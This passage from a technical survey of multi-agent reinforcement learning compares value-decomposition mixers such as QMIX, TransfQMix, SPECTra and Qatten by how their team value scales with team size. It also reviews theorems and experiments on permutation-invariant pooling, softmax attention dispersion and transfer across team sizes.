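Now agent 3 joins. In a real network, the other agents' rows would also change because they attend to agent 3, but the example keeps those rows fixed. The averages become $b_1 = (0.2, 0.2)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.4)$, while $b_2$ stays at 0.5. The first layer gives (4.95, 4.45) and the team value is 5.25.

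Agent 3's action value is the average of the other two, so adding it leaves the team's average action value unchanged. The team value still rises by 42%, because the first layer adds up one term per agent. Alternatively, the mixer could sum the rows for $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$ instead of averaging them, or it could keep those averages and also divide the first layer's sum over agents by $n$.

| Rule | Two agents | Three agents |
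|---|---|---|
| Action values summed, other parameters averaged (attention QMIX) | 3.70 | 5.25 |
| Everything summed | 8.80 | 18.45 |
| Everything averaged | 2.20 | 2.22 |

For a large team of similar agents, the team value grows roughly in proportion to $n$ under the first rule, to $n^2$ under the second, and not at all under the third. Averaging the parameters thus removes only one of the two factors of $n$. These growth rates assume that the hidden units stay positive. ELU levels off at −1 for negative inputs, so in a task with large negative rewards the biases have to supply much of the team value.

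### A transformer over agents, tokens and entities

TransfQMix gets all its mixing parameters from one transformer. Its input has a row for each agent's hidden state, three extra rows called recurrent tokens, and a row for each entity in the true state:

$$X_t = \big[\, h^1_t, \dots, h^n_t,\; w^{b_1}_{t-1},\; w^{W_2}_{t-1},\; w^{b_2}_{t-1},\; e_{1,t}, \dots, e_{k,t} \,\big]^\top$$

That makes 19 rows for five marines against six and 28 for eight against nine. After two transformer blocks, the $n$ rows that began as hidden states form $W_1$. The three tokens become $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$, with one more learned layer reducing the last from a vector to a number. The mixer does not use the entities' output rows, since attention has already moved their information into the other rows.

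The tokens serve the same purpose as averaging in attention QMIX. There are always three, so the parameters they produce have the same shape for any team size. They start each episode as zeros and are carried from one time step to the next, which gives the mixer a memory. Gallici and colleagues argue that this makes the training targets more consistent over time.

The agents' hidden states are a natural starting point for $W_1$, because each agent computed its action values from its hidden state. The transformer adds the other agents' hidden states and the true state of the battle, which the agent could not access. Each agent appears twice in the input, once as a hidden state and once as an entity. The formula contains no tag that links the two rows, so attention would have to match them by content.

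For monotonicity, Gallici and colleagues take absolute values of $W_1$ and $w_2$, as QMIX does. They also describe applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to $b_2$. Monotonicity doesn't require that, since this bias doesn't change how the team value responds to an agent's value. If the description is literal, the ReLU would prevent $b_2$ from lowering the team value. Absolute values don't limit a row's total as a softmax does. The first layer still adds one term per agent, so the team value again tends to grow with $n$.

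### A hidden layer as wide as the team

Park and colleagues let the hidden layer itself grow in SPECTra. Each agent supplies a query and a key, and the weight from agent $i$'s action value to hidden unit $j$ is the size of the match between agent $i$'s query and agent $j$'s key:

$$W_1[i,j] = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{r} \big|\, q_i^{(r)} \cdot k_j^{(r)} \,\big|$$

Here $r$ indexes the attention heads and $c$ is a scaling constant. The matrix $W_1$ is $n \times n$, so five agents get five hidden units and 25 weights, and ten agents get ten hidden units and 100 weights. The absolute value, used without softmax, keeps every weight non-negative. For the bias vector, a stored seed vector provides the query, and its match with each agent's key gives one number per hidden unit. Reordering the agents reorders the rows and columns of $W_1$ and the entries of the bias in the same way, and leaves the last layer's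 sum unchanged.

Park and colleagues give the second layer the same type of hypernetwork, which would return another $n \times n$ matrix, but a single team value needs a single column. They presumably use a seed query to produce that column, though their formula does not show it.

On that reading, SPECTra's team value grows faster with team size than attention QMIX's does. Going from five agents to ten doubles both the number of hidden units and the number of terms in each. If the action values and weights keep their typical size, the team value quadruples. This is the "everything summed" rule from the worked example, though derived differently. Training at the new size can correct the scale, but the correction needed is larger than for attention QMIX.

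The mixer has no parameters tied to team size. In SMACv2's battles of ten against ten, SPECTra with this mixer has about a third as many parameters as HPN with QMIX's ordinary mixer, and about a quarter as many at twenty against twenty. The mixer also needs less compute than TransfQMix's. With 27 agents and 30 enemies, computing $W_1$ takes 729 query-key products per head, whereas TransfQMix's mixer scores all 87 of its rows against each other, which takes 7,569 per head and layer. This saving matters less than it would in the agent network, because at each time step the mixer runs once and the agent network runs once per agent. Park and colleagues found that training took about as long with the nonlinear mixer as with VDN's sum.

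### One weight and one bias per agent

A mixer can also do without the hidden layer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Value Decomposition*, train vans that move bicycles between the docking stations of a bike-sharing scheme, with more vans on duty in the rush hour than later. Their mixer, AVD, runs self-attention over the vans, joins a description of the whole system to each van's output row, and computes one weight $w_v$ and one bias $b_v$ from the result:

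$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{v} \big( |w_v|\, Q_v + b_v \big)$$

In any given state, this is a weighted version of VDN's sum. It can give one van more weight than another, but it cannot combine their values nonlinearly as a hidden layer can. The mixer accepts any number of vans because everything in the formula, including the biases, is a sum over vans. The number of stations must stay the same, because the system description lists the stock of bicycles at every station in one fixed-length vector.

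### Passing values along a graph

Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the agents as the nodes of a graph. Their agents send each other messages over a simulated radio channel that loses some of them, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the message arrived. The mixer, part of a system called CLOVER, starts each node with that agent's action value and updates it twice:

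$$z_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big( W_i\, z_i + \xi_i \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} z_j \Big)$$

$\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agents whose messages reached agent $i$, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function. A hypernetwork shared by all nodes computes $W_i$ and $\xi_i$ from the global state and agent $i$'s observation, and absolute values keep them non-negative. The mixer then adds the final node vectors into a single vector, which has 64 numbers regardless of team size, and passes it through a small network with non-negative weights.

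Hu and Krishnamachari considered attention but chose a plain average over neighbours, because softmax weights that depend on the action values break monotonicity. Suppose a mixer for two agents weights each value by the softmax of the values. With values 0 and −3, the second agent's weight is 0.05 and the weighted average is −0.14. If the second agent finds a better action and its value rises to −2, its weight rises to 0.12 and the average falls to −0.24. The agent's better action has lowered the team value, so the agents can no longer choose their actions separately.

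The objection does not apply to attention over the state, as in attention QMIX, because the weights do not depend on the agents' chosen values. It also does not apply to TransfQMix. That mixer reads the agents' hidden states, but an agent's hidden state at a given moment is the same whichever action it then chooses, so the weights do not change when its actions are compared.

The graph updates and final sum in CLOVER's mixer work for any number of nodes, but its hypernetwork takes the global state as one vector of fixed length. If that vector lists every agent, as state vectors usually do, the hypernetwork has to change with the team size. Hu and Krishnamachari trained teams of three to five agents, each in its own task, and did not transfer a network between team sizes.

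### Attention without a free team size

The same detail decides the matter for Qatten, an early mixer built on attention. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, compute a query from the global state and a key from each agent's own features, such as its position and health. A softmax across the agents gives agent $i$ a weight $\lambda_{i,r}$ in head $r$, and the team value is

$$Q_{tot} = c(s) + \sum_{r=1}^{4} w_r(s) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_{i,r}\, Q_i$$

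The softmax makes the agents' weights positive, and an absolute value does the same for the head weights $w_r$. In the simpler version, all the $w_r$ equal 1.

Yang and colleagues justify this linear form with a theorem that any team value is approximately a weighted sum of the agents' values near the best joint action. The proof assumes continuous actions, so the theorem motivates the design but does not cover the StarCraft experiments, where actions are discrete. On one map, they also added each agent's action value to its key to make the mixer less linear. Hu and Krishnamachari warn about this step, which removes the guarantee of monotonicity.

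Qatten's softmax across agents accepts any number of keys, but the networks that compute the query, the head weights and $c(s)$ take StarCraft's global state as input in a single vector with a block for every unit. As published, Qatten therefore only fits the armies of one map. An entity-based encoding of the state would remove this limit. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that QPLEX, whose mixer grew large in the earlier parameter counts, builds on Qatten.

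The most direct support for weighting agents individually comes from Qatten's results in a battle where each side has 4 Banelings and 20 Zerglings. Banelings explode on contact and largely decide the fight. Qatten won 97% of these battles and QMIX 62%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to Qatten's ability to concentrate on four agents out of 24. However, agents that learned independently, with no mixer, also won 97%, so the gap may be due more to QMIX's trouble with 24 inputs than to the value of attention.

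Khan, Ahmed and Sukthankar (2022), in *Transformer-based Value Function Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft*, go further and replace the whole mixer with a transformer, TransMix, which has no hypernetwork. The query comes from the state, the keys from the agents' action values, and the value vectors from the agents' histories. They state that the transformer does not depend on the order of the agents. However, linear layers first map the inputs to a fixed width of 512, and a side connection concatenates all the agents' action values and histories before another linear layer. That layer depends on both the order and the number of agents, so TransMix is designed for a fixed team. Khan and colleagues also describe no constraint that keeps the weights non-negative, so the design does not guarantee that the agents' individual choices together form the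 team's best joint action.

### How large the team value ought to be

The table compares the mixers on the question from the worked example. The last column assumes that agents' values and the mixer's weights keep their typical size, and ignores the biases.

| Mixer | What keeps the weights non-negative | Accepts a new $n$ as published | Growth of the team value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | every weight is 1 | yes | $n$ |
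| QMIX | absolute value | no | – |
| Attention QMIX | softmax across hidden units | yes | $n$ |
| TransfQMix | absolute value | yes | $n$ |
| SPECTra | absolute value | yes | $n^2$ |
| AVD | absolute value | yes | $n$ |
| CLOVER | absolute value | only if the state vector does not grow | $n$ |
| Qatten | softmax across agents, absolute head weights | only with a new state encoding | none |
| TransMix | no constraint described | no | – |

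Attention QMIX and Qatten both apply a softmax to the weights, but adding an agent increases the total weight only in attention QMIX, where each agent's weights sum to 1. Qatten's agents share one unit of weight per head, so an added agent reduces the others' shares. With four heads and every $w_r$ equal to 1, Qatten multiplies an agent's value by 0.8 on average in a team of five and by 0.5 in a team of eight.

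Which behaviour is right depends on the task. In Spread, every landmark adds to the reward, so a team value that grows with $n$ is roughly right. In StarCraft, Yang and colleagues note that the benchmark scales its rewards so that a team can earn at most about 20 on every map. If a team is sure to win, and ignoring discounting, VDN's agents must have values averaging about 4 in a team of five and 2.5 in a team of eight. A marine that sees the same situation in both battles should act the same way, but its values have to differ.

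The bike-sharing results are more extreme. When London's stations started 20% full, customers made 6,765 rentals with no vans. With AVD controlling the vans, they made 7,224 with two vans per district and 7,335 with four, so doubling the number of vans raised the total by 1.5%. Most of the team value does not depend on the vans, and a good mixer should put it into the bias. But AVD adds one bias per van, so four vans start out with twice the total bias of two, and the network has to learn to halve each van's bias.

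A network can learn such corrections if its inputs show how many agents there are. One could also rescale the team value directly. *HySTAR* (2026), which links the agents in a fixed ring, does this by normalising the team value within each batch of training data. This corrects the overall scale, but if a batch contained both small and large teams, the large teams' values would still be separated from the small teams'.

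The scale of the team value affects learning but not which action ranks highest, because multiplying by a positive number keeps the actions in the same order. If the team value is 60% too high, every agent receives a large error during training, including those whose choices were already good.

### When the mixer matters for transfer

The mixer is used only during training. If an agent network is trained with five marines, frozen, and then used to control eight, deleting the mixer or replacing it with a random one would not change any moves. A mixer that accepts any team size therefore cannot improve the frozen network's zero-shot play at the new size. It can only affect what the agent network learns beforehand, because it determines how much of each training error reaches each agent.

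UPDeT pairs an agent network that works for any team size with QMIX's ordinary mixer. Gallici and colleagues call it only partially transferable because the mixer needs retraining for every new task, and Park and colleagues list it as scalable with VDN but not with QMIX. Both descriptions are right if the team will be trained further on the new task. In zero-shot play, a UPDeT network trained with QMIX can be used in a larger battle as easily as one trained with VDN, because the mixer is used only during training.

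To continue training at a new team size with QMIX's ordinary mixer, the experimenter has to build a new mixer with more inputs and start it from random weights. The agents are already trained, but the first errors reach them through this untrained mixer and can damage what they have learned. VDN never needs rebuilding, but its team value jumps when the number of agents changes. A mixer that accepts any team size keeps what it learned about combining agents' values, but its team value jumps in a similar way unless its weights shrink as the team grows.

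Training on several team sizes at once is also a reason to use one mixer that can handle them all. The alternative is a shared agent network with a separate mixer for each size. Each mixer could then learn its own scale, but only from episodes with that team size. A shared mixer learns from every episode, but it has to learn one rule that gives the right scale for every size.

The hardest case is a team that changes size mid-episode. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, each district has four vans until ten in the morning and two after that. The training target for the last step with four vans is the reward plus the team value with two vans at the next step. If the mixer's output halves when two vans leave, the target falls too, even though customers will still rent nearly as many bicycles. AVD can compensate through its weights and biases, while a plain sum with the same agent network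 has to compensate through the vans' own values.

In London, AVD served more customers in total than that plain sum in every setting. With the stations 20% full at the start, its lead was 124 rentals with two vans, 116 with four and 152 when the number of vans changed. At 30% full, the leads were 96, 168 and 184. The lead was largest at both fill levels when the team changed size, as one would expect if the mixer matters most there. But the differences are small next to totals of more than 7,000, and Li and colleagues' table doesn't show the spread between training runs, so chance could account for the ordering.

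## What can be proved about pooling when the number of entities changes

In the agent network, pooling is the step that must handle a different number of entities. Researchers have proved a good deal about pooling, mostly outside reinforcement learning. Their theorems establish what information pooling preserves about a set, but much less about whether the actions chosen afterwards are good.

### Embed, sum, transform

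Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, gave the basic form. A function of a set $X$ ignores the order of the elements exactly when one can write it as

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

The function $\phi$ embeds each element separately, a sum pools the embeddings, and $\rho$ transforms the result. HPN's read-out, which sums separately embedded entities, has this form.

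The theorem applies when the possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its proof embeds element number $c$ as $4^{-c}$. The base-4 digits of the sum then show which elements the set contains, so $\rho$ can compute any function of the set from it.

Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* that no neural network can use this trick in practice. Networks compute continuous functions, but this code gives unrelated values to nearly identical elements and requires $\rho$ to react to vanishingly small differences. The code also fails when elements repeat. For example, four copies of element 3 sum to $4 \cdot 4^{-3} = 4^{-2}$, the code for a single element 2.

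If $\phi$ and $\rho$ are continuous, the summed vector needs at least $M$ entries to represent every continuous, order-independent function of up to $M$ numbers, and $M$ entries are enough. The proof of the lower bound uses the maximum. If the sum of embeddings determines the maximum of any set, one can find the largest element, subtract its embedding, find the next largest from what remains, and repeat until the whole set is known. Different sets must therefore have different sums, but a continuous function cannot map $M$ independent numbers to fewer than $M$ without giving some different inputs the same output.

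Networks only need to approximate a function, and for the maximum this is far easier. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, give a formula that needs only one summed number:

$$\max(X) \;\le\; \frac{1}{a}\log\sum_{x \in X} e^{ax} \;\le\; \max(X) + \frac{\log M}{a}$$

With $a = 10$, the error is at most 0.24 for 11 elements and 0.28 for 17, so this approximation carries over well to larger sets. But some other functions can't be approximated well when the summed vector is too small. One is the largest element minus the second largest plus the third largest, and so on. With fewer than $M$ entries in the summed vector, the worst error on this function is as large as if the network always gave the same answer.

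A pooled vector of width 32 is therefore not guaranteed to be wide enough for SMAC's battle of 27 against 30, which has 57 entities, even if each entity had only one feature. Good play may not require a function that needs so many dimensions, though, and Wagstaff and colleagues stress that many functions need far fewer. The theorem also covers only which functions a network could represent with the right weights, so it doesn't show that weights learned with 11 entities will work with 17.

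### What a sum, a mean and a maximum keep

Each way of pooling loses different information, as three small sets show:

| Set | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {1, 1, 2, 2} | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 2} | 5 | 1.67 | 2 |

The mean depends on the proportions of the elements but not on their number. The maximum depends only on which distinct elements are present. The sum depends on both the proportions and the number of elements. If every embedding includes a constant 1, that entry of the sum is the number of elements, and dividing the sum by it gives the mean.

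The mean of the IS_AGENT flag, which marks team members, is 5/11 both when five marines face six and when ten face twelve. A network that averages over entities can therefore represent the ratio between the two sides but not the total number of units. A sum preserves both, but if training never involved more than 11 entities, the later layers have not been trained on a count of 17.

The choice of pooling affects transfer even in a single linear layer. Zaheer and colleagues prove that a linear layer mapping $M$ numbers to $M$ numbers is permutation equivariant only if each output is $\lambda x_i + \gamma \sum_j x_j$, with the same $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for every $i$. The same two weights can be applied to any $M$. To subtract the mean from three numbers, the layer must learn $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = -1/3$. Given the five numbers (1, 4, 7, 4, 4), whose mean is 4, it then turns the 1 into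 −5.67 instead of −3. A layer that pooled with a mean would be right at both sizes. If the task were to sum the numbers, mean pooling would be the wrong choice, because the layer would learn to multiply the mean by three and would still do so when given five numbers.

In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up sets of at most 10 digits and tested them on sets of up to 100. Sum pooling stayed much more accurate than two recurrent networks that read the digits one by one. When the digits were handwritten images, with sets of up to 50, accuracy fell about as much as expected from misread digits alone. If the network misreads 1% of digits, about 40% of sets of 50 contain at least one mistake. Addition is a favourable case for transfer because the correct answer is itself a sum.

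*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of how to match pooling to the task. The theory starts with a choice of rule for when inputs of different sizes are equivalent. Under duplication, a set is equivalent to the same set with every element repeated equally often, which suits the mean. Under zero-padding, a set is equivalent to the same set with zeros added, which suits the sum if $\phi(0) = 0$. A network is transferable if it gives equivalent inputs the same output and its output changes continuously under a suitable distance between inputs of different sizes. Its outputs on two samples from the same population then approach each other as both samples grow.

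Levin and colleagues emphasise that the equivalence has to fit the data and the task. Duplication doesn't quite fit Spread, because copying every agent and every landmark would put two agents in each spot and make them collide. A result about growing samples also gives little assurance for teams of five or eight agents, which are small samples.

### Counting with softmax attention

Softmax attention computes a weighted mean, so with a fixed query it cannot register duplication either. Suppose $m$ copies replace each entity. The scores stay the same, and the factor $m$ cancels:

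$$o' = \frac{\sum_e m \exp(s_e)\, v_e}{\sum_e m \exp(s_e)} = \frac{\sum_e \exp(s_e)\, v_e}{\sum_e \exp(s_e)} = o$$

Adding heads or stacking self-attention layers doesn't help. The same cancellation happens in every head. In each layer, every copy of a row gets the same output as that row did in the original set, so the next layer also receives a duplicated set. If a mean follows the last layer, the network gives the same output for the original and duplicated sets.

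A single row that occurs only once is enough to restore the count. An agent observes itself exactly once, however many others there are. If its own row and $c$ other rows all have the same score, its own row gets weight

$$\alpha_{\text{self}} = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

An IS_SELF flag can carry this weight into the output, and later layers can compute $c$ from it. The memory rows in UPDeT and TransfQMix can serve the same purpose, because each agent has only one such row. Concatenating the agent's own features with the pooled vector would not help, because those features don't depend on $c$.

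Larger counts are harder to tell apart. Going from 4 other entities to 5 lowers the weight on the agent's own row from 0.200 to 0.167, but going from 29 to 30 lowers it only from 0.033 to 0.032. A head can make large counts easier to distinguish by giving the other entities lower scores. If all $c$ of them score 3 below the agent's own row, the weight on that row is $1/(1 + c\,e^{-3})$, which falls from 0.409 to 0.401 between 29 and 30, a drop more than seven times as large. If the other entities' scores differ, the weight reflects a weighted count, in which a dangerous enemy might count for more than a distant ally.

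Even when the count is available to a network, the network may respond to it incorrectly at new sizes. Units die during a battle, so training with eight against nine also includes smaller numbers of living units, but training with five against six never includes 17. This is one reason to expect transfer to smaller teams to be easier than transfer to larger ones.

### One relevant entity in a growing crowd

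Sometimes a network should ignore most entities and respond to one, such as the only enemy within range. Softmax attention finds this harder as the set grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove it in a short lemma. Let the scores of $n$ entities lie between fixed limits that are $\delta$ apart, and let the softmax divide each score by a temperature $\theta > 0$ before exponentiating it. Then every weight satisfies

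$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_e \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

The upper limit comes from dividing the largest possible numerator by $n$ times the smallest possible term. The lower limit follows in the same way. Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ don't change with $n$, every weight eventually shrinks like $1/n$, an effect called dispersion.

A second theorem extends this to transformers whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary. The proof uses the vocabulary only to bound the inputs. Entity features such as health and distance are usually bounded too, so the same reasoning should apply to an agent network built from transformer layers.

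The table gives the weight of one relevant entity whose score is 3 above each of the others, at the usual temperature of 1. The last column gives the score gap it would need to keep a weight of 0.8.

| Other entities | Battle | Weight with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 5 against 5 | 0.69 | 3.6 |
| 19 | 10 against 10 | 0.51 | 4.3 |
| 50 | – | 0.29 | 5.3 |
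| 59 | 30 against 30 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 500 | – | 0.04 | 7.6 |

For teams of 5 to 30, dispersion is a moderate problem. The relevant entity's weight falls from 0.69 to 0.25, a much smaller drop than the near-total loss among 500 entities. A score lead of 5.5 instead of 3.6 would prevent the drop. Score gaps of that size are possible. When Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma language models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged nearly 6. But training only on small battles puts little pressure on a network to learn a larger lead than those battles require.

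The size of the army also overstates how many entities share the attention weight, because only visible entities receive any. If the new units are relevant, such as five more enemies within range, the weight should spread out.

SPECTra's attack-value read-out applies no softmax across the enemies, so the final choice of target stays sharp with any number of enemies. Dispersion can still affect that choice indirectly, because the query comes from a memory built partly with softmax attention.

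To see the effect in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. The table gives accuracy on larger sets with ordinary softmax and with the adaptive temperature described below, averaged over ten training runs.

| Items | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
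|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 97.1% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 97.1% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

At 64 items, slightly more than the 60 units in a battle of 30 against 30, the network still had 94.3% accuracy. Dispersion may not account for the whole decline, because the items came from the same distribution at every size. In larger sets, the two largest items therefore tend to lie closer together and are harder to tell apart.

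### Remedies for dispersion

Lowering the temperature makes the weights sharper. At zero, all the weight goes to the highest score, which hurts when the network has given that score to the wrong item. Adaptive temperature is a compromise that measures how spread out the weights are and lowers the temperature by an amount fitted in advance. The trained network needs no other changes. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it. Adaptive temperature made no difference at 32 items and added 0.2 percentage points at 64, so it would probably do little for teams of ordinary size.

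Earlier methods multiply the scores by $\log n$, so the leads grow with the number of entities. If the multiplier is set to give a lead of 3 among ten entities, the lead is 5.3 among sixty. The relevant entity's weight then rises from 0.69 to 0.78, whereas it would fall to 0.25 if the lead stayed at 3. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes a softmax designed for inputs of varying size. Language models trained with it from the start performed better on longer texts, and replacing the ordinary softmax in trained models also helped somewhat.

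Sparse attention goes further and gives some entities a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses $\alpha$-entmax, a family of such rules in which $\alpha$ controls how sparse the weights are. If $k$ entities share the highest score and lead the rest by at least

$$\Delta = \frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

then each gets weight $1/k$, however many others there are. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and one relevant entity, a lead of 2 is enough. The entity in the earlier table, with its lead of 3, would keep all the weight among 5 others or among 500.

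The same property can prevent a head from counting entities. If an agent's own row leads all the others by more than 2, its weight is 1 however many others there are. Counting with softmax depends on dispersion, so a remedy that suits a head that selects one target may harm a head that measures the size of the battle. Attention without normalisation, another option that Veličković and colleagues list, avoids dispersion but makes it harder to rank entities. Its output, like a sum, can also grow with the number of entities.

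Softmax can also fail in the opposite way. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained transformers on sequences of 11 to 40 numbers to judge statements such as "every number is positive". The models still did well on much longer sequences of ordinary numbers, but one unusually large number, such as 70, took nearly all the attention, so the models ignored the rest. A new team size could cause this if it brought features outside the trained range, such as greater distances on a bigger map.

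Naim and colleagues replace the exponential $e^x$ with $(1 + b|x|)^{\mathrm{sgn}(x)\,p}$, where $b$ and $p$ are learned. This function grows more slowly, so one huge score dominates less, but a moderate lead may also count for less. With $b = p = 1$, a score of 3 gets four times the weight of a score of 0, compared with about twenty times under the exponential. They also tried other temperatures, entmax and a related sparse rule, but none consistently improved results on their tasks. The right correction therefore depends on whether the network spreads its attention too widely or concentrates it too much.

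### What ignoring the order saves

Permutation invariance leaves less to learn at a given team size. In *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) consider $N$ agents that are interchangeable: relabelling them changes neither the rewards nor what happens next. They prove that some optimal joint policy treats all labellings alike, so a search restricted to such policies can still find an optimum.

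Counting the agents in each state, without tracking which agent is which, can greatly reduce the number of joint states. With five possible states per agent, ten labelled agents have 9,765,625 joint states but only 1,001 possible sets of counts. With twenty agents, the numbers are about 95 trillion and 10,626. In general, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions per agent, the search space shrinks from order $(|S||A|)^N$ to order $N^{|S|}$ when there are more agents than states. StarCraft units rarely share exactly the same position and health, so the reduction there comes mainly from ignoring the order of distinct units, which gives a factor of 120 for five units and 40,320 for eight.

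This result concerns joint policies, which can coordinate agents in ways that agents acting separately cannot. Suppose two agents in the same state must take different jobs. A joint policy can pick one of the two assignments at random and always succeed, without favouring either agent. If the agents instead run the same network separately and each choose a job at random, they succeed only half the time. Role labels solve this problem, but the agents are then no longer interchangeable.

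The same paper proves a convergence result for MF-PPO, a learning method whose networks average over the agents. After $K$ rounds of training, the gap to the best policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. The theorem requires wide enough networks, a value network that can represent the value of every policy considered, and a number of observed agents that grows at least as fast as $K^3$. Leaving constants aside, ten rounds would require about a thousand agents.

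More agents help in this setting because the theory treats the population as a distribution and each agent as a sample from it. That may be reasonable for a very large swarm, but adding a sixth marine to a squad of five changes the battle itself.

### Bounds across team compositions

The nearest thing to a guarantee across team sizes comes from Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. They describe each agent $i$ by a vector $c_i$ of $d$ capabilities, such as speed and accuracy, and give it an influence weight $a_i$. The influence weights sum to 1. Rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, depend linearly on the weighted capabilities. For the reward in state $s$, with a fixed matrix $W_R$, this means

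$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \,\langle c_i, W_R\, s\rangle$$

If another agent joins and the existing weights shrink to make room for it, the best achievable value changes by at most

$$|V^*_{n+1} - V^*_n| \;\le\; \frac{a_{n+1}\,(s_{max} + \gamma\, d\, V_{mid})}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\; \Big| \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i c_i - c_{n+1} \Big|_\infty$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s_{max}$ limits the size of the reward terms, and $V_{mid}$ is half the highest achievable value. The last factor is the largest difference in any one capability between the new agent and the team's weighted average. A similar bound holds when an agent leaves. For two teams described in this way, the loss from reusing one team's optimal policy in the other is at most twice the corresponding bound on the difference in value.

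An agent identical to its teammates makes the last factor zero, so the bound implies that a sixth identical marine adds nothing to the best value that five could reach. This would be badly wrong in a battle against six enemies. The theorem is correct, but its assumption that influence weights sum to 1 doesn't fit the battle, because it makes the reward an average over agents, which cannot reflect the advantage of having more of them.

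For agents that do differ, the bound is often too loose to use. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 100. With three capabilities, $s_{max} = 1$, $V_{mid} = 50$ and a sixth agent of equal influence, the bound is about 2,500 times the capability difference. It is informative only if that difference is below 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mahajan and colleagues checked three of their bounds with QMIX in a small fruit-gathering game, where an agent's capabilities are how much each type of fruit is worth to it. The measured differences stayed within the bounds, including when an agent left.

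The results also extend to tasks that are only approximately linear, with an added error term. The guarantees weaken quickly when rewards depend on products of capabilities. If the products have up to $k$ factors, the upper bound on how far a small change in one agent can move the reward grows like $k\,2^k$, which is 8 for $k = 2$ and 10,240 for $k = 10$. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that such tasks are hard, but it fits the intuition that transfer is difficult when success requires just the right combination of agents.

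### The best policy for one size may fail at the next

Any guarantee across team sizes depends on an assumption about how the task changes with team size. Without one, the best policy for $n$ agents may not extend to $n+1$. For example, suppose several agents stand at different distances from a bridge, and each chooses once whether to cross or wait. The team earns 1 for every agent that crosses, but if more than five step onto the bridge, it collapses and the team earns nothing.

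With one to five agents, the team does best when everyone crosses. With six, that policy earns 0, while the team could earn 5 if the farthest agent waited. The rule "cross if fewer than five others are closer to the bridge" is optimal for every team size, and an attention network that can count could represent it. But "always cross" earns just as much with up to five agents, so training on those sizes doesn't favor the better rule.

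A better architecture or learning algorithm cannot solve this. On a second bridge with no limit, teams of up to five would have the same experiences as on the first, so any training procedure confined to those sizes would produce the same policy for both. Six agents crossing together would earn 0 on the first bridge and 6 on the second, so no single policy can be best on both. Training with six agents would reveal the limit of five, but a bridge with a limit of six would then cause the same problem at seven.

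The change is usually less abrupt. Suppose killing an enemy takes ten shots. Five marines firing at the same enemy kill it in two volleys and waste nothing, but twenty marines waste half of every volley. They may still win, but would do better to split their fire between two enemies.

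## Experiments that swap one component at a time

Researchers run ablations to find out what a network will learn, since theorems about pooling only describe what it could represent. They replace one part of the network, leave the rest alone, and train both versions on the same task. The papers on attention QMIX, UPDeT, TransfQMix, SPECTra and HPN all include such comparisons, though some of the swaps changed more than one component.

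### Averaging in place of attention

Iqbal and colleagues compared attention with simpler pooling in a version of SMAC where army sizes vary from battle to battle but both sides always have the same units. They used three sets of battles. Each side has 3 to 8 Zealots and Stalkers in the first set, 3 to 6 Zealots and Stalkers plus up to two Colossi in the second, and 3 to 6 Marines and Marauders plus up to two Medics in the third. On each set, they trained attention QMIX and a version with mean pooling in place of the attention layers for 10 million steps. To keep the number of parameters comparable, they gave the mean-pooling version extra layers, applied to each entity before the averaging. Over six training runs, mean pooling did worse than attention, and maximum pooling did slightly worse than mean pooling.

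Averaging may not account for the whole gap. In attention QMIX, only the query identifies the acting agent, and a mean has no query. Unless something else marks the acting agent, two marines that see the same units get the same pooled vector, even if one is nearly dead. Iqbal and colleagues don't describe any such mark. The hide-and-seek network avoided this problem by joining the agent's own features to the average. Simply replacing attention with a mean would lose more information in the mixer, where the hypernetworks have no visibility mask, so every agent would receive the same row of weights. Attention therefore beat an average that had probably lost some information about which agent was acting, and a better-designed average might have come closer.

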